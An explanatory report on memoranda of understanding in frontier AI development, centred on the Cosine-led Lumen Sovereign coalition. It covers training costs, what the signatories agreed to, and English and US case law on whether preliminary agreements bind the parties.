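# Memoranda of Understanding and Industry Consortia in Frontier AI Development

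## What is a memorandum of understanding, and where does it enter the making of an AI model?

A memorandum of understanding (MoU) is a signed document in which two or more organisations record what they intend to do together, usually without making it legally enforceable. Universities sign them with foreign universities, ministries with other ministries, and companies with possible buyers. In recent years governments, banks, defence firms and telecoms companies have also signed them with AI developers, the companies that train AI models and decide what goes into them. Some of these memoranda concern existing models. Organisations sign others before training starts, hoping to influence what the developer builds the model for and which standards it has to meet. The models are often called "frontier models", which means general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time,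 though developers also use the term for models that have not yet shown such capability.

### The MoU and its relatives

Calling a document a memorandum of understanding says little about whether it is legally binding. According to the University of Cambridge's *Memorandum of Understanding (MOU)*, a guide for the university's own staff, the title has no specific meaning in English law. In Cambridge's template, the three clauses about what the partners hope to do are not binding, but the remaining clauses are. Griffith University's *MoU vs Agreement* (2024), an Australian fact sheet, warns staff that the title doesn't make a document harmless, since many MoUs contain binding confidentiality clauses and some even contain commitments to pay money. The term is also ambiguous in diplomacy. British practice reserves it for non-binding texts, but a presentation on the Council of Europe website notes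 that some other states use it for binding ones too.

Lawyers have several more names for much the same thing. Practical Law's *Memorandum of Understanding*, a template for American commercial lawyers, lists "letter of intent", "term sheet" and "heads of terms" as alternatives. When people distinguish between these documents, it is mostly by how far the talks have got. An MoU may record only that two organisations want to explore something. A letter of intent usually comes from a buyer or partner with a particular deal in view, and heads of terms (or heads of agreement) set out the main points of that deal, such as its object, price and duration. Simmons & Simmons' *United Kingdom*, a guide to English law on negotiations, explains that heads of terms are not normally binding, because they leave too much open. Parties who want to make sure they are not bound add the words "subject to contract".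 They often make binding exceptions for confidentiality, costs and exclusivity (a promise not to negotiate with anyone else for a while). Baker McKenzie's *Preliminary documents* describes binding confidentiality and exclusivity clauses as customary in British letters of intent for company acquisitions.

All these documents are preliminary to a definitive agreement, a binding contract that may follow and that a court would enforce. A party that breaks that contract can owe damages, while one that walks away from the non-binding part of an MoU usually loses only some reputation.

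Unlike an MoU, a public pledge has no counterparty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, counts 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated documents on how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Most such commitments are voluntary, and a company can rewrite its own pledge without asking anyone. Any other signatory to an MoU can complain, ask for a meeting or decline to buy.

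| Document | Who signs | What it usually commits them to |
|---|---|---|
| Memorandum of understanding | Two or more organisations, often before they know what the project will involve | Nothing enforceable about the project itself; sometimes confidentiality |
| Letter of intent | A prospective buyer or partner and the other side | Nothing enforceable about the deal; often confidentiality and a period of exclusive talks |
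| Heads of terms | The parties to a planned deal, once they have its main points | Nothing on price or delivery before the contract; often confidentiality, exclusivity and costs |
| Definitive agreement | The parties that decide to go ahead | Work and payment, with damages for a breach |
| Public pledge | One company, or several side by side, with no counterparty | Whatever the company chooses to keep to, under public scrutiny |

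### From purpose to deployment

Making an AI model starts with deciding which tasks it should perform, for whom and on whose machines. A specific task, such as investigating money-laundering alerts for a bank, is called a use case.

The developer then collects and cleans data. This data determines which languages and subjects the model will know well. Engineering Group, an Italian technology company, trained its model EngGPT2 on 2.5 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one), roughly a quarter of them Italian.

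The developer chooses the architecture next, or at the same time. This is the internal layout of the network, including how many layers it has, how much text it can take in at once, and how it splits text into tokens. EngGPT2 is a "mixture of experts", a network with many specialised parts of which only a few work on any given token. It has 16 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and uses about 3 billion of them at a time. The architecture also matters to a customer that has to run the model on its own servers, because the model's size determines what hardware the customer must buy.

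In pre-training, the next stage, the model learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing. This produces a base model that has broad knowledge but doesn't reliably respond to users in a helpful or appropriate way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that pre-training a leading system takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

Later training turns the base model into something a customer can use. The developer may first continue training on longer documents and better data, which is called mid-training. Post-training follows and has two main techniques. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good examples. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and the developer's software rewards the better ones.

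Developers test throughout, typically alternating between post-training and testing until the model meets its specification. A customer may also have an acceptance test, an agreed check that the model must pass before the customer has to take it or pay for it. Deployment then adds the software around the model (filters, search, access to files) and puts the whole system into daily use, with monitoring and updates afterwards.

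The stages overlap, and different companies sometimes carry out different stages. The design phase matters most for a design-stage MoU. During this phase, the model's purposes, data, architecture, tests and conditions of use are still undecided.

### What a late request costs

*EngGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) reports the computing time for each stage of training in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour. Pre-training took about 235,000 GPU-hours, the adaptation to long documents 2,000, mid-training 12,000 and post-training 4,000. At the paper's price of €2 per GPU-hour, a developer could repeat all of post-training for about €8,000 if a customer asked for a change that affected only that stage. A change to the architecture or the pre-training data would mean repeating pre-training and every later stage, for around €500,000. EngGPT2 is a small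 model. A leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and few developers would start again at that price for one customer.

The ratio is sometimes less lopsided. For *Olmo 3* (2025), an open American model with 32 billion parameters, pre-training and mid-training took about 47 days and post-training took nine. The developers later ran reinforcement learning for another 21 days on a smaller set of chips. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes an Indian project that continued training an existing base model. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning took about 18,000 of the roughly 53,000 recorded GPU-hours, or a third. Starting from an existing base makes a project far cheaper, but somebody else has already made the earliest choices, and a customer cannot reopen them unless the developer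 abandons the base.

Removing data after training is harder still. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers use the term "machine unlearning", acknowledges that retraining a frontier-scale model without some of its data is often prohibitively expensive, and that the original pipeline or the records of where the data came from may no longer exist. The developer can still train the model not to reveal the material, but that is a weaker guarantee than never having used it, and a bank's lawyers may care about the difference. Governance standards, the requirements on how a developer builds, documents, tests and controls a model, are also harder to meet later. If one of them requires a full record of data sources, the developer has to keep that record from the first day.

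Money aside, some evidence suggests that data works better when it is introduced early. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), by a team at the data-curation company DatologyAI, reports an experiment on models with one billion parameters. The team pre-trained some on general web text alone and others on the same text with a small amount of specialist material (chemistry, music notation or mathematical proofs) mixed in. It then fine-tuned all of them on the specialist material. The models that had seen this material early needed 1.4 to 1.75 times fewer pre-training tokens to reach the same specialist performance, and on proofs a small model outperformed one three times its size. DatologyAI has a commercial interest in this conclusion, and the gains in prediction error were modest, between 0.8 and 2 per cent. The team also found that small specialist datasets work better when added later in pre-training,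 which may apply to a bank with a few thousand well-documented cases.

*Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (Feng, Ghosal and colleagues, 2026) may offer the more interesting result for organisations that plan to adapt a model themselves. The researchers trained small models on one subject, then fine-tuned them on another and measured how much of the first they retained. Models whose pre-training had already included the first subject forgot less, although they had appeared no better than the rest right after post-training. An acceptance test on the day of delivery could therefore miss the difference. When the total amount of subject data was fixed, the best approach was to use some of it during pre-training and the rest later.

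Values seem to follow a similar pattern, with exceptions. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short reflections based on a written set of principles into about a tenth of the pre-training documents. Models that saw these reflections from the beginning followed the principles more faithfully, and made better choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas, than models that saw them only near the end of pre-training. But the models that saw them late resisted "jailbreaks" (prompts that trick a model into giving harmful answers) at least as well. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied when the interventions began, and often got the most robust models by starting 20 to 60 per cent of the way through pre-training rather than at the beginning.

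A model can also change substantially late in its development. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a Chinese model family whose larger model rose from 58.4 to 72.6 on a software-engineering benchmark during reinforcement learning, which cost $2.6 million. The experiments on early data and early values used models of at most three billion parameters, and their results may not be as strong in frontier models. The cost argument seems to me the firmer of the two, and it depends on what the customer wants.

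A filter on the model's answers or a log of who used it can wait until deployment because it affects only the surrounding software, but a new language, a smaller model or a ban on certain training data must be addressed before deployment.

### Who signs with whom

Three quite different arrangements in AI go under the name of MoU.

Future customers may sign an MoU with a single developer. LSEG, the owner of the London Stock Exchange, announced in *Accelerating trusted AI adoption* (2026) that it would work under an MoU with Cosine, a London developer, on the use cases, security requirements and governance standards of Lumen Sovereign. This is a planned British "sovereign model", meaning one that a country or its own organisations train and run without dependence on foreign suppliers. Such customers can offer a developer knowledge of their own work and the prospect of a sale. They have the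 most to gain from an early start, but Cosine had already chosen a type of architecture and a budget of 500,000 GPU-hours when it announced the whole group in *Building Lumen Sovereign* (2026).

A government may sign a memorandum with a single developer, as Britain's technology ministry, DSIT, did with OpenAI in July 2025. In the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides agree to look for uses of advanced models in public services and business, explore investment in infrastructure, and exchange technical information about risks. The developer already has its models at this point, so the government mainly influences where and how they are used, and perhaps the models that follow.

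A public body may also sign with many firms, as the US Department of Energy did for the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up science with AI. The department's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) lists chipmakers, cloud companies and rival AI developers. With so many firms, the signatories have no single product to shape. Instead, the firms join a pool of possible partners for the department.

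People often call the groups that form around such projects consortia. A consortium is a group of organisations that cooperate on a shared project while staying separate. Its members may sign a full contract or only MoUs. Cosine prefers to call its own group a "coalition". Neither word is really needed for a bilateral understanding like the one between the British government and OpenAI.

### The central question

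How can a document that compels nobody still affect what a developer builds?

In *Deal Momentum*, Hwang (2018) asked American lawyers who handle mergers of private companies a closely related question: why do clients who can afford and know how to write binding contracts often begin with a document they expressly mark as non-binding? The clients then behave as though it bound them, and almost always go on to sign a definitive agreement on similar terms. In Hwang's account, the parties sign the first document once they have resolved most of their uncertainty and the deal is already likely, so signing reflects the deal's momentum rather than causing it. The document still helps them organise the work and signal that they are serious. Earlier scholars had argued that some threat of damages keeps both sides honest while they spend money investigating the deal, but Hwang doubts this because the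 parties go out of their way to avoid court enforcement.

If that held for AI as well, an MoU between a bank and a developer would be good evidence of the bank's interest and would change little by itself. But merger parties sign after most of their initial investigation, and the company for sale already exists. A bank that signs in the design phase has no model to investigate. It doesn't know how well the model will work or what it will cost, so there is less reason to expect a contract. The bank also has more opportunity to influence the model. If it explains in the first month what its money-laundering investigators do with an alert, the developer can choose its data and tests accordingly at little extra cost, and may well want to because it hopes to sell to the bank. If the developer ignores the advice, the bank can refuse to buy the model, but it can't use an ordinary non-binding MoU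 to insist on a different one.

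## What did the institutions behind Lumen Sovereign agree to?

The companies that signed memoranda with Cosine in June 2026 are in much the same position as that bank. They agreed to help decide what Lumen Sovereign should be able to do and which security and governance requirements it should meet. Cosine's announcement and the press reports mention no promise to pay for the model, buy it or use it. Cosine had a small staff, a large allocation of public computing time and about six months until its own deadline.

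### A start-up with time on a supercomputer

Alistair Pullen, Yang Li and Sam Stenner founded Cosine in 2022. Its main business has been coding agents, AI programs that write and repair software largely on their own, for organisations that can't send their code to somebody else's server. According to Tech.eu's *Cosine goes from benchmark leader to cornerstone of UK sovereign AI strategy* (2026), the product handles more than 38 programming languages, including old ones such as COBOL and Fortran that banks and defence systems still depend on. It runs on the customer's own machines, if necessary "air-gapped", or cut off from every outside network.

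In April 2026 the British government chose Cosine as one of the first companies in its £500 million Sovereign AI programme. Cosine received 500,000 GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol, and the programme's venture arm got an option to invest in the company's next funding round. The award is half the maximum of a million GPU-hours that the UK Sovereign AI Fund advertises. Isambard-AI has 5,400 chips, according to *UK Sovereign AI* (Hazell, 2026), an article for the Bristol centre that runs it, so the award equals just under four days' use of the whole machine.

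The award filled a gap in what Cosine could offer. Li told Tech.eu that the company had been selling defence contractors a secure product for two years, but could not tell them that the model came from a British training run. Pullen, the chief executive, said in July on the Machine Learning Street Talk podcast episode *Why a Nation Can't Outsource Its Frontier AI* (2026) that a start-up that raised $50 million to $100 million for such a project would spend a good part of it on computing. He also said that in January he had not expected to attempt anything like it. Five months later, Cosine was announcing partners for the model.

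### Who signed, and who is only on the list

Cosine presented its coalition on 8 June 2026 at the opening of London Tech Week. Prime Minister Keir Starmer promised about £400 million for specialist AI chips at the same event, and several newspapers reported the two stories together.

The published lists differ slightly. Cosine names thirteen organisations that are giving "input", then describes the coalition as signing a memorandum, but doesn't say which of them signed. IT Brief UK's *Cosine assembles UK coalition for sovereign AI model* (2026) lists eleven signatories and three further partners: Era4, the consumer-health company Haleon and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The Next Web's *Britain’s Cosine rallies BT, HSBC, and BAE to build a “sovereign” AI* lists the same eleven signatories. Tech.eu's June report and FinTech Global's *Cosine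 builds UK’s first sovereign frontier AI model* omit HSBC. Both describe the companies they name as "among" the signatories, so they don't contradict the longer lists, and HSBC may have confirmed late.

Mobile News' *Vodafone backs AI platform to keep government data off foreign systems* reported on 22 July that Vodafone Business had since signed an MoU too.

| Organisation | Reported role | Differences between the lists |
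|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems, Babcock, BT, Leonardo UK, Lloyds, LSEG, NatWest, PwC, Telefónica Tech UK&I, Thales UK | Signatories | None in the four press lists above |
| HSBC | Signatory | Absent from Tech.eu and FinTech Global |
| Vodafone Business | Signatory | Joined after the June lists |
| Era4, Alan Turing Institute | Partners | Cosine lists them alongside the signatories |
| Haleon | Partner | Absent from Cosine's announcement |

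These differences affect what one can infer about the model. For example, Cosine wants Lumen Sovereign to help coordinate clinical trials, but Haleon is the only health company on any of these lists, and none of the reports counts it as a signatory. The banks and defence firms, by contrast, have signed a document about the design.

### What the memoranda cover

According to all the accounts, every signatory, not only LSEG, will help define the use cases, security requirements and governance standards. City AM's *Britain’s first sovereign AI model secures blue-chip backing* lists "commercial applications" instead of use cases. Mobile News reports that Vodafone Business will contribute its knowledge of secure communications, cloud services and cyber security, while Cosine leads the development.

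Cosine promises on its project page, *The Sovereign Frontier Model*, that members will "help define" the standards that the model "must meet". That could mean anything from filling in a questionnaire to holding a veto. The page doesn't explain who settles disagreements between members or who decides whether the finished model complies. Members may well disagree, since a bank that wants to process thousands of money-laundering alerts a day has reason to prefer a small, cheap model, while a defence contractor with decades of old code may want the largest one it can get.

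The number of documents is uncertain. Cosine writes of "a memorandum of understanding", which suggests a single shared document. The Next Web describes each company signing one, and Tech.eu uses the plural. If the memoranda are separate, each member has an understanding only with Cosine, and Cosine alone would see all the requests and decide how to reconcile them.

The rest of the terms are unknown. Neither the announcements from Cosine and LSEG nor the press reports quote a clause of any memorandum, and they mention no fee, stake in the company or the model, duty to buy or voting rule. Some of these terms may exist privately, since companies rarely disclose them in press releases. The Next Web calls the documents "memoranda, not contracts", whereas City AM's *Starmer* refers to signed agreements. Only the wording of the documents could show which description is legally more accurate.

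Cosine has been more specific about what members will receive. It promises them progress updates and previews of the model's abilities during training, then early access so they can test the model internally before its commercial launch. That is useful to a company deciding whether to buy. But Cosine doesn't suggest that members could delay the launch if their tests went badly.

The timetable on the same page also limits how much of the design members could influence. Cosine scheduled its tests of the architecture for the second quarter of 2026, which ended three weeks after it announced the coalition. By then it had narrowed the main configuration to a fairly tight range and decided roughly how to split its computing time between programming and everything else. Vodafone Business joined in the third quarter, when Cosine planned to do the main scale-up of the model. Companies that signed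 in June or July could probably influence the later training, the tests and the conditions of use, but they probably had little say in the basic design unless Cosine had consulted them privately beforehand.

### What the members themselves promised

Five signatories supplied statements for Cosine's announcement, and LSEG published its own longer statement the next day. The statements range from general goodwill to something close to a customer's interest.

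Babcock, which maintains warships and submarines for the Royal Navy, comes closest to wanting the product. Peter Passaro, its head of AI and data, wrote that the company is actively looking for sovereign AI tools and that Cosine offers "a completely UK native and highly customisable AI stack". He expects the two companies to jointly design and create highly specific models for Babcock's defence work, which sounds more like a series of custom projects than one general model for a dozen members. He also described Cosine as one of several British start-ups Babcock is cultivating.

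LSEG undertakes to help define the requirements that the model must meet "from the outset", drawing on its experience with financial data. It is more guarded about buying the model, and insists in the same statement that firms should be free to choose the technology providers that suit them best, "without undue restrictions". LSEG sells data and software to financial firms around the world, many of which use American AI, so it has little reason to tie itself to one British supplier. NatWest's head of AI, Graham Smith, also left room for other suppliers when he wrote of collaborating with partners "in the UK and overseas".

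BAE Systems committed to the least. Its technology director, Robert Merryweather, called Lumen Sovereign "an encouraging example of innovation in practice", which doesn't imply that BAE took part in the project. He added that working with start-ups puts BAE at the forefront of adoption, but didn't say what it would adopt. BT's Chris Keone offered expertise in digital infrastructure and cyber security, and wrote mostly about the needs of BT's customers rather than BT's own.

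The other six June signatories (HSBC, Leonardo, Lloyds, PwC, Telefónica Tech and Thales) have no statement in the announcement. None of the five signatories quoted promised to use Lumen Sovereign once it exists. This is limited evidence of the companies' interest, because communications departments word such quotations carefully, and a company with a keen engineering team may still issue a cautious one. BT and Leonardo have been bolder about what the state should do, and are among the companies calling on ministers to commit £20 billion to AI sovereignty, according to an article listed in Cosine's *Newsroom*.

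### Built from scratch, or enlarged?

How sovereign the model can be depends partly on where its training begins, and the published accounts conflict on exactly this point.

The Next Web, citing Cosine, reported that the company would build the model "from scratch" instead of fine-tuning an open-source one. Tech.eu wrote that Cosine would use its own datasets at every stage of training and would not adapt "an existing open-source checkpoint", which is a saved copy of a trained model.

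Cosine's own technical summary, published the same day, instead describes a plan to take a "known-good" mixture-of-experts architecture and "upcycle" it to a larger size. EngGPT2 is a smaller example of such a network. The experts are parallel blocks within the network's layers, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. Despite the name, developers don't normally assign one expert to law and another to COBOL. The division of labour emerges during training and is often hard to interpret.

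Cosine expects to use between 192 and 256 experts, with six active for each token. The enlarged model would have a trillion parameters and use 49.2 billion of them for each token. It could therefore store a great deal of knowledge while doing about a twentieth of the calculation per token that a conventional network of the same size would need. The customer would still have to hold all trillion parameters in memory, which takes about a terabyte at one byte each.

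Upcycling normally starts from an already trained network. The developer copies or adds experts, then keeps training so that the copies gradually diverge.

Lumen Sovereign appears to start from trained parameters, and Cosine hasn't identified whose they are. Cosine's summary describes "continual pre-training", which requires a model that has already been pre-trained, and Pullen spoke of "continued pre training" on the podcast too. The summary also includes a step called instruction recovery, which makes sense only if the starting model could already follow instructions and might lose some of that ability during training. The word "architecture" in the summary could mean that Cosine is borrowing only a design and will train the parameters from zero, but the rest of the summary makes that hard to believe.

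They might be Cosine's own, in which case Tech.eu's report would be correct as well. But Cosine's announcement doesn't name any earlier model that the company pre-trained itself. According to Cosine's *Lumen Outpost* (2026), its current coding model is a fine-tuned version of Kimi-K2.6, an openly available model from the Chinese company Moonshot. This shows that Cosine has been willing to build on foreign models for the same kind of customer, though not that Lumen Sovereign has the same base or even a Chinese one. It's also possible that Cosine told journalists about its datasets, which may well be entirely its own, and that "from scratch" overstated what it told them.

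If Cosine really trained every parameter itself, it could tell a member which documents went into the model and train a successor without waiting for anyone abroad to release a new base model. The claim of sovereignty would then be about as strong as it can be for a model that depends on foreign chips.

If Cosine enlarged somebody else's model, the claim would be weaker, though for many purposes still useful. The members' most concrete fear is that a foreign government or company might cut them off. That happened in the very week of the announcement. Anthropic switched off its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers after a US export order barred foreign nationals from using them, as Hazell recounts. A bank that has a model's parameters on its own servers in Britain can keep running it through such an order, wherever the first version came from. (The podcast's description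 presents this ban as the whole reason for Cosine's project. In fact the compute award and the coalition both came earlier, although Pullen said that the ban brought many more companies to his door.)

Enlarging a foreign model doesn't give it a British origin. The first developer chose the original data, and Cosine may have no complete record of it. A hidden weakness in the original parameters could survive the additional training. The licence might impose conditions, and the next generation might depend on another foreign release. A bank that only wants to avoid losing access may not mind. But Passaro's description of the stack as "completely UK native" would be inaccurate, and a defence contractor would have good reason to ask which base model was used before relying on the finished one.

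The project depends on American hardware in either case, since Isambard-AI runs on Nvidia chips. When the podcast's host, Tim Scarfe, raised this, Pullen replied that the machine is already in Britain and that he didn't see what the US could do about it. That is a fair answer for one training run, but less reassuring about repairs or the chips that members would have to buy to run the model themselves. Pullen also mentioned that Cosine uses some private computing on the side, though it does the main work on Isambard-AI. The June reports described the model as training there "entirely".

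### Can thirty people do it?

According to the summary of an article in Cosine's newsroom, "Can a 30-person start-up build Britain's answer to OpenAI?", the company has about 30 employees and $15 million in funding. Tech.eu in April and The Next Web in June had both reported $8 million, so Cosine may have raised more since. The difference is negligible by the standards of frontier AI. The computing award is also modest. It is about twice the computing that Engineering Group used for EngGPT2, a model with roughly a sixtieth of the parameters planned for Lumen Sovereign.

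On Machine Learning Street Talk, Scarfe asked Pullen how Cosine could do with millions what American companies do with billions. Pullen said the main difference is who runs the models. OpenAI and Anthropic need enormous data centres to serve their huge numbers of users. Cosine licenses its models to customers, who run them on their own or rented chips, so Cosine has to pay only for training. Pullen argued that the project is viable within a narrow scope, helped by some new training methods and by large companies explaining exactly what they need.

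He said there "isn't a huge amount of room for error" and that Cosine would have to do less reinforcement learning than he would like, though he would do more with ten times the computing power.

The licensing argument is sound but limited. Licensing moves a cost from Cosine to the members, who would need the hardware for a trillion-parameter model. As Pullen acknowledged, it does not make training cheaper.

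Pullen also said on the podcast that the number of active parameters is one of the main reasons the best American models are ahead. He guessed, from an outside analysis, that Anthropic's Opus uses around 150 billion at a time, and thought that a developer who didn't at least match this kind of architecture would struggle to reach the same level. He cited a Chinese model with 30 to 50 billion as one held back in this way. Lumen Sovereign's planned 49.2 billion falls inside that range. Nobody outside Anthropic knows the true figure for Opus, and good data can make up for some of the gap, but by Pullen's own reasoning his model is unlikely to match the leaders.

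The project's breadth is another difficulty. Cosine's expertise is in code, where software can check an answer by running it. Pullen called reinforcement learning "way, way harder" in fields such as law, which have no such check, and admitted that he didn't know the solution. Lumen Sovereign's priority uses include legal document review and the investigation of money-laundering alerts, where it can take months to learn whether an alert was justified. The members could help considerably here, because they employ the people who can judge whether an answer is good.

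Press reports have also credited Cosine with beating OpenAI and Anthropic on independent coding benchmarks for two years running. Pullen was more modest about Lumen Outpost, which he said was definitely not an Opus or a Mythos. His description is probably the better guide to how it compares overall with the strongest American models.

### December 2026

In June, Cosine set a target of delivering the model in late 2026, and the press wrote of deployment by the end of the year. Hazell wrote that month that Cosine "is training" Lumen Sovereign, but in the episode published on 13 July, Pullen said the team was still experimenting and that training on Isambard-AI would follow "very soon".

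At the beginning of December, Cosine's project page still called Lumen Sovereign a "planned" model, with early access for members in the last quarter of 2026 and a commercial launch in the first quarter of 2027. The June reports could be read as promising a product that banks could use by Christmas, so this may be a delay of some months. But Cosine may have intended this timetable all along, if "delivery" referred to a test version for members.

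Cosine doesn't say on the page which of the earlier steps it has completed, and it gives no test results, price or customer names. Its newsroom lists no release of the model either. The members should be receiving their first working versions about now, but Cosine has not announced whether they have.

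## Which obligations does a memorandum create, and which does it not?

Nobody has published a clause of the Lumen Sovereign memoranda, so outsiders can't tell which promises in them a court would enforce. English law probably governs them, because Cosine and the companies that signed all operate in Britain. English judges treat such documents fairly predictably, but American, German and French judges would differ on some points that matter to anyone who spends money before a contract exists.

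### What a judge looks for

To decide whether a memorandum is binding, a judge asks whether the parties intended to create legal relations, meaning that they wanted their promises to be enforceable in court. The judge also asks whether the terms are certain enough for a court to know what to enforce. *Pre-contractual documents* (2023), by the law firm RPC, notes that the document's title doesn't settle the question.

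The UK Supreme Court, in *RTS Flexible Systems Limited v Molkerei Alois Müller Gmbh & Company KG* (2010), gave the usual statement of the test for whether parties have bound themselves. The test is objective, so judges look at what the parties communicated to each other by words or conduct and ignore what either privately thought. A bank whose lawyers regarded an MoU as a courtesy cannot rely on that belief if its letters and actions suggested otherwise. The parties may also bind themselves while leaving important points open, as long as the deal works without settling them.

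Whether the parties intended to be bound is a separate question from whether the terms are certain enough to enforce, but a vague promise is weaker evidence that anyone meant to be bound by it. Between companies, the side that denies any intention to be bound must prove there was none, and the burden is heavy. This is why lawyers write "subject to contract" or "not legally binding" into a preliminary document even when the wording is so vague that the warning seems unnecessary.

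English law also requires consideration, which means a promise binds only if the other side gives something in return, unless the promise is in a deed. Even a small return is enough. For example, two companies that each promise to keep the other's secrets have both given consideration.

### One document, two answers

A single document can contain both binding and non-binding clauses. In 2013 Pretoria Energy was looking for a site for a plant that turns maize into gas, and Blankney Estates owned a disused flax factory in Lincolnshire. They signed heads of terms for a 25-year lease at £150,000 a year, which also covered growing maize, supplying fertiliser and selling gas. They agreed not to negotiate with anyone else to the detriment of these terms until 31 July 2014. They did not mark the document "subject to contract".

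Pretoria then applied for planning permission and rented about 350 acres from another farmer to grow maize. It got permission in June 2014. But Blankney lost confidence in the project after the exclusivity period ended, and in November it told Pretoria that it had made arrangements with someone else. Pretoria sued, arguing that the clause about the lease had bound Blankney all along.

By the time *Pretoria Energy Company (Chittering) Ltd v Blankney Estates Ltd* (2023) reached the Court of Appeal, the parties agreed that the exclusivity clause in their heads of terms had been binding and that the clauses on maize, fertiliser and gas had not. They disputed only whether the agreement for a lease was binding, and Pretoria, which argued that it was, lost. Lowery (2023) gives the reasons in a briefing on the case. The first draft of the full lease ran to more than 40 pages, while the heads of terms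 left out construction, insurance and environmental compliance, as well as the start date that a lease must have. The parties also meant to exclude the tenant's statutory right to stay on, but had not yet gone through the required procedure.

The remaining reason is that Pretoria would not have needed eight months of protection from rival tenants if Blankney had already committed to a 25-year lease. A binding exclusivity clause in an MoU can therefore be evidence that the rest of the document is not binding.

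These heads of terms were more precise than most design-stage memoranda, since they specified a rent, a site and a duration. A promise to "help define" a model's standards, with no price, specification or delivery date, gives a judge far less to enforce. Pretoria spent money in reliance on the document, but that didn't make it a lease either.

### Work that starts before the contract

Conduct after signing can change which obligations a memorandum creates. In February 2005 the dairy company Müller sent RTS, a maker of automated equipment, a letter of intent for production lines at its Market Drayton site, at a price of £1,682,000. RTS was to start at once, and the companies were to sign a full contract within four weeks, based on the MF/1 standard terms. If Müller cancelled in the meantime, it would cover RTS's costs but not its lost profit. Both companies later accepted that the letter,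 despite its name, had been a binding contract while it lasted.

RTS and Müller extended the letter to the end of May and then let it lapse. Their representatives kept exchanging drafts of the full contract, which included a clause that it would take effect only when each side had signed a copy and exchanged it with the other. They never signed it, but by 5 July they had agreed on practically everything, and RTS continued building while Müller continued to pay. On 25 August they agreed that RTS would deliver one line before the other. By November they were in dispute, which raised the question of whether they had a contract.

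The trial judge found a contract for the work at the agreed price, but without the MF/1 terms. The Court of Appeal found no contract. The UK Supreme Court found a contract on all the terms the companies had negotiated. In its view, an honest and reasonable business person would have concluded by 25 August that both sides had dropped the requirement to sign. The companies had agreed the price, done much of the work, and changed the order without anyone suggesting that there was no contract to change.

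A lot of money depended on which terms applied, because the negotiated terms limited RTS's liability. Müller feared that under them it could claim only 2.5 per cent of the price, about £42,000, if the equipment failed its performance tests. Müller had noted in the draft test schedule what the schedule still needed to provide, but it never followed this up, and the companies used RTS's own test plan instead. A bank that lets a developer begin before the two have written an acceptance test could face a similar dispute.

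Judges are reluctant to conclude that parties have dropped a "subject to contract" condition. The Supreme Court distinguished the case from the earlier *British Steel v Cleveland Bridge*, in which the seller worked at the buyer's request while they were still arguing over whose standard terms would apply. One side's terms left the seller's liability for late delivery unlimited and the other's excluded it, and the judge found no contract.

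Members of an AI coalition are unlikely to create a contract by attending workshops or trying a free preview, because they have ordered nothing and agreed no price. A contract is more likely if a member asks for its own version of the model, agrees a fee by email, accepts delivery and then requests changes. Babcock, which hopes to develop highly specific models with Cosine, seems the member most likely to form a contract this way.

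### Promises to keep talking

Some memoranda also contain a promise to negotiate the next agreement in good faith, which has little legal force in England. In 1987 a couple named Miles were selling a photographic processing business and its premises, and two brothers named Walford offered £2 million. Mr Miles promised to break off talks with anyone else if the brothers' bank confirmed by Friday that it would finance the purchase. The bank confirmed in time, but the couple sold to another company for the same price. The Walfords believed the business was worth about £3 million and sued for the difference.

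The prospective buyers lost in the House of Lords in *Walford and Others v Miles and Another* (1992). Lord Ackner concluded that "a bare agreement to negotiate has no legal content." He regarded negotiators as adversaries, each entitled to threaten to leave and to do so, and he did not see how a court could judge whether one had left for a proper reason. The promise not to deal with rivals might have been enforceable by itself, because a seller can easily tell whether he is keeping it, but Mr Miles had not said how long it would last. One judge in the Court of Appeal had been willing to enforce it for a "reasonable" time. The Lords refused, because that time would have ended only when the two sides had failed to agree in good faith, which would have brought back the duty to negotiate in good faith that they had just rejected.

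The Walfords did keep £700 for wasted expenses, because the trial judge had found that Mr Miles's assurances were misrepresentations and the sellers no longer contested that award. English law lets a negotiator walk away but does not allow them to mislead the other side during the talks.

American courts take promises to negotiate more seriously. In *Enforcing Preliminary Agreements*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the law professors Choi and Triantis explain that US law contains no general duty to bargain in good faith, but that parties can create one by agreement. They see memoranda and term sheets as ground rules for the remaining negotiation. Companies use them to protect money they must spend early, to stop each other from shopping around, and to fix some risks, such as an interest rate, before settling the rest.

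The leading case is *Teachers Ins. and Annuity Ass'n v. Tribune Co* (1987), decided by the US District Court for the Southern District of New York. Tribune, which owned the New York *Daily News*, wanted to borrow $76 million for 14 years at 15.25 per cent. Five lenders had turned it down. The sixth, the pension insurer Teachers, sent a commitment letter calling the arrangement "a binding agreement". Tribune's outside lawyer advised against signing a letter with that phrase. Tribune signed anyway, adding that its board still had to approve. Interest rates then fell steeply, and Tribune refused to continue unless Teachers accepted a new condition about how Tribune could account for the loan.

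Judge Leval described two kinds of binding preliminary agreement, which lawyers now call Type I and Type II. The International Bar Association's *When and how to pull levers* traces these labels to this case. In a Type I agreement, the parties have settled every point they thought worth negotiating and lack only the formal document, so either can demand performance straight away. In a Type II agreement, they have settled the main terms and commit themselves to negotiate the others in good faith. If they still fail to agree, neither owes the other anything, but neither may renounce the deal, abandon the talks or insist on conditions that contradict the settled terms. Leval classed the Tribune letter as Type II, so Tribune could not leave merely because it could now borrow more cheaply.

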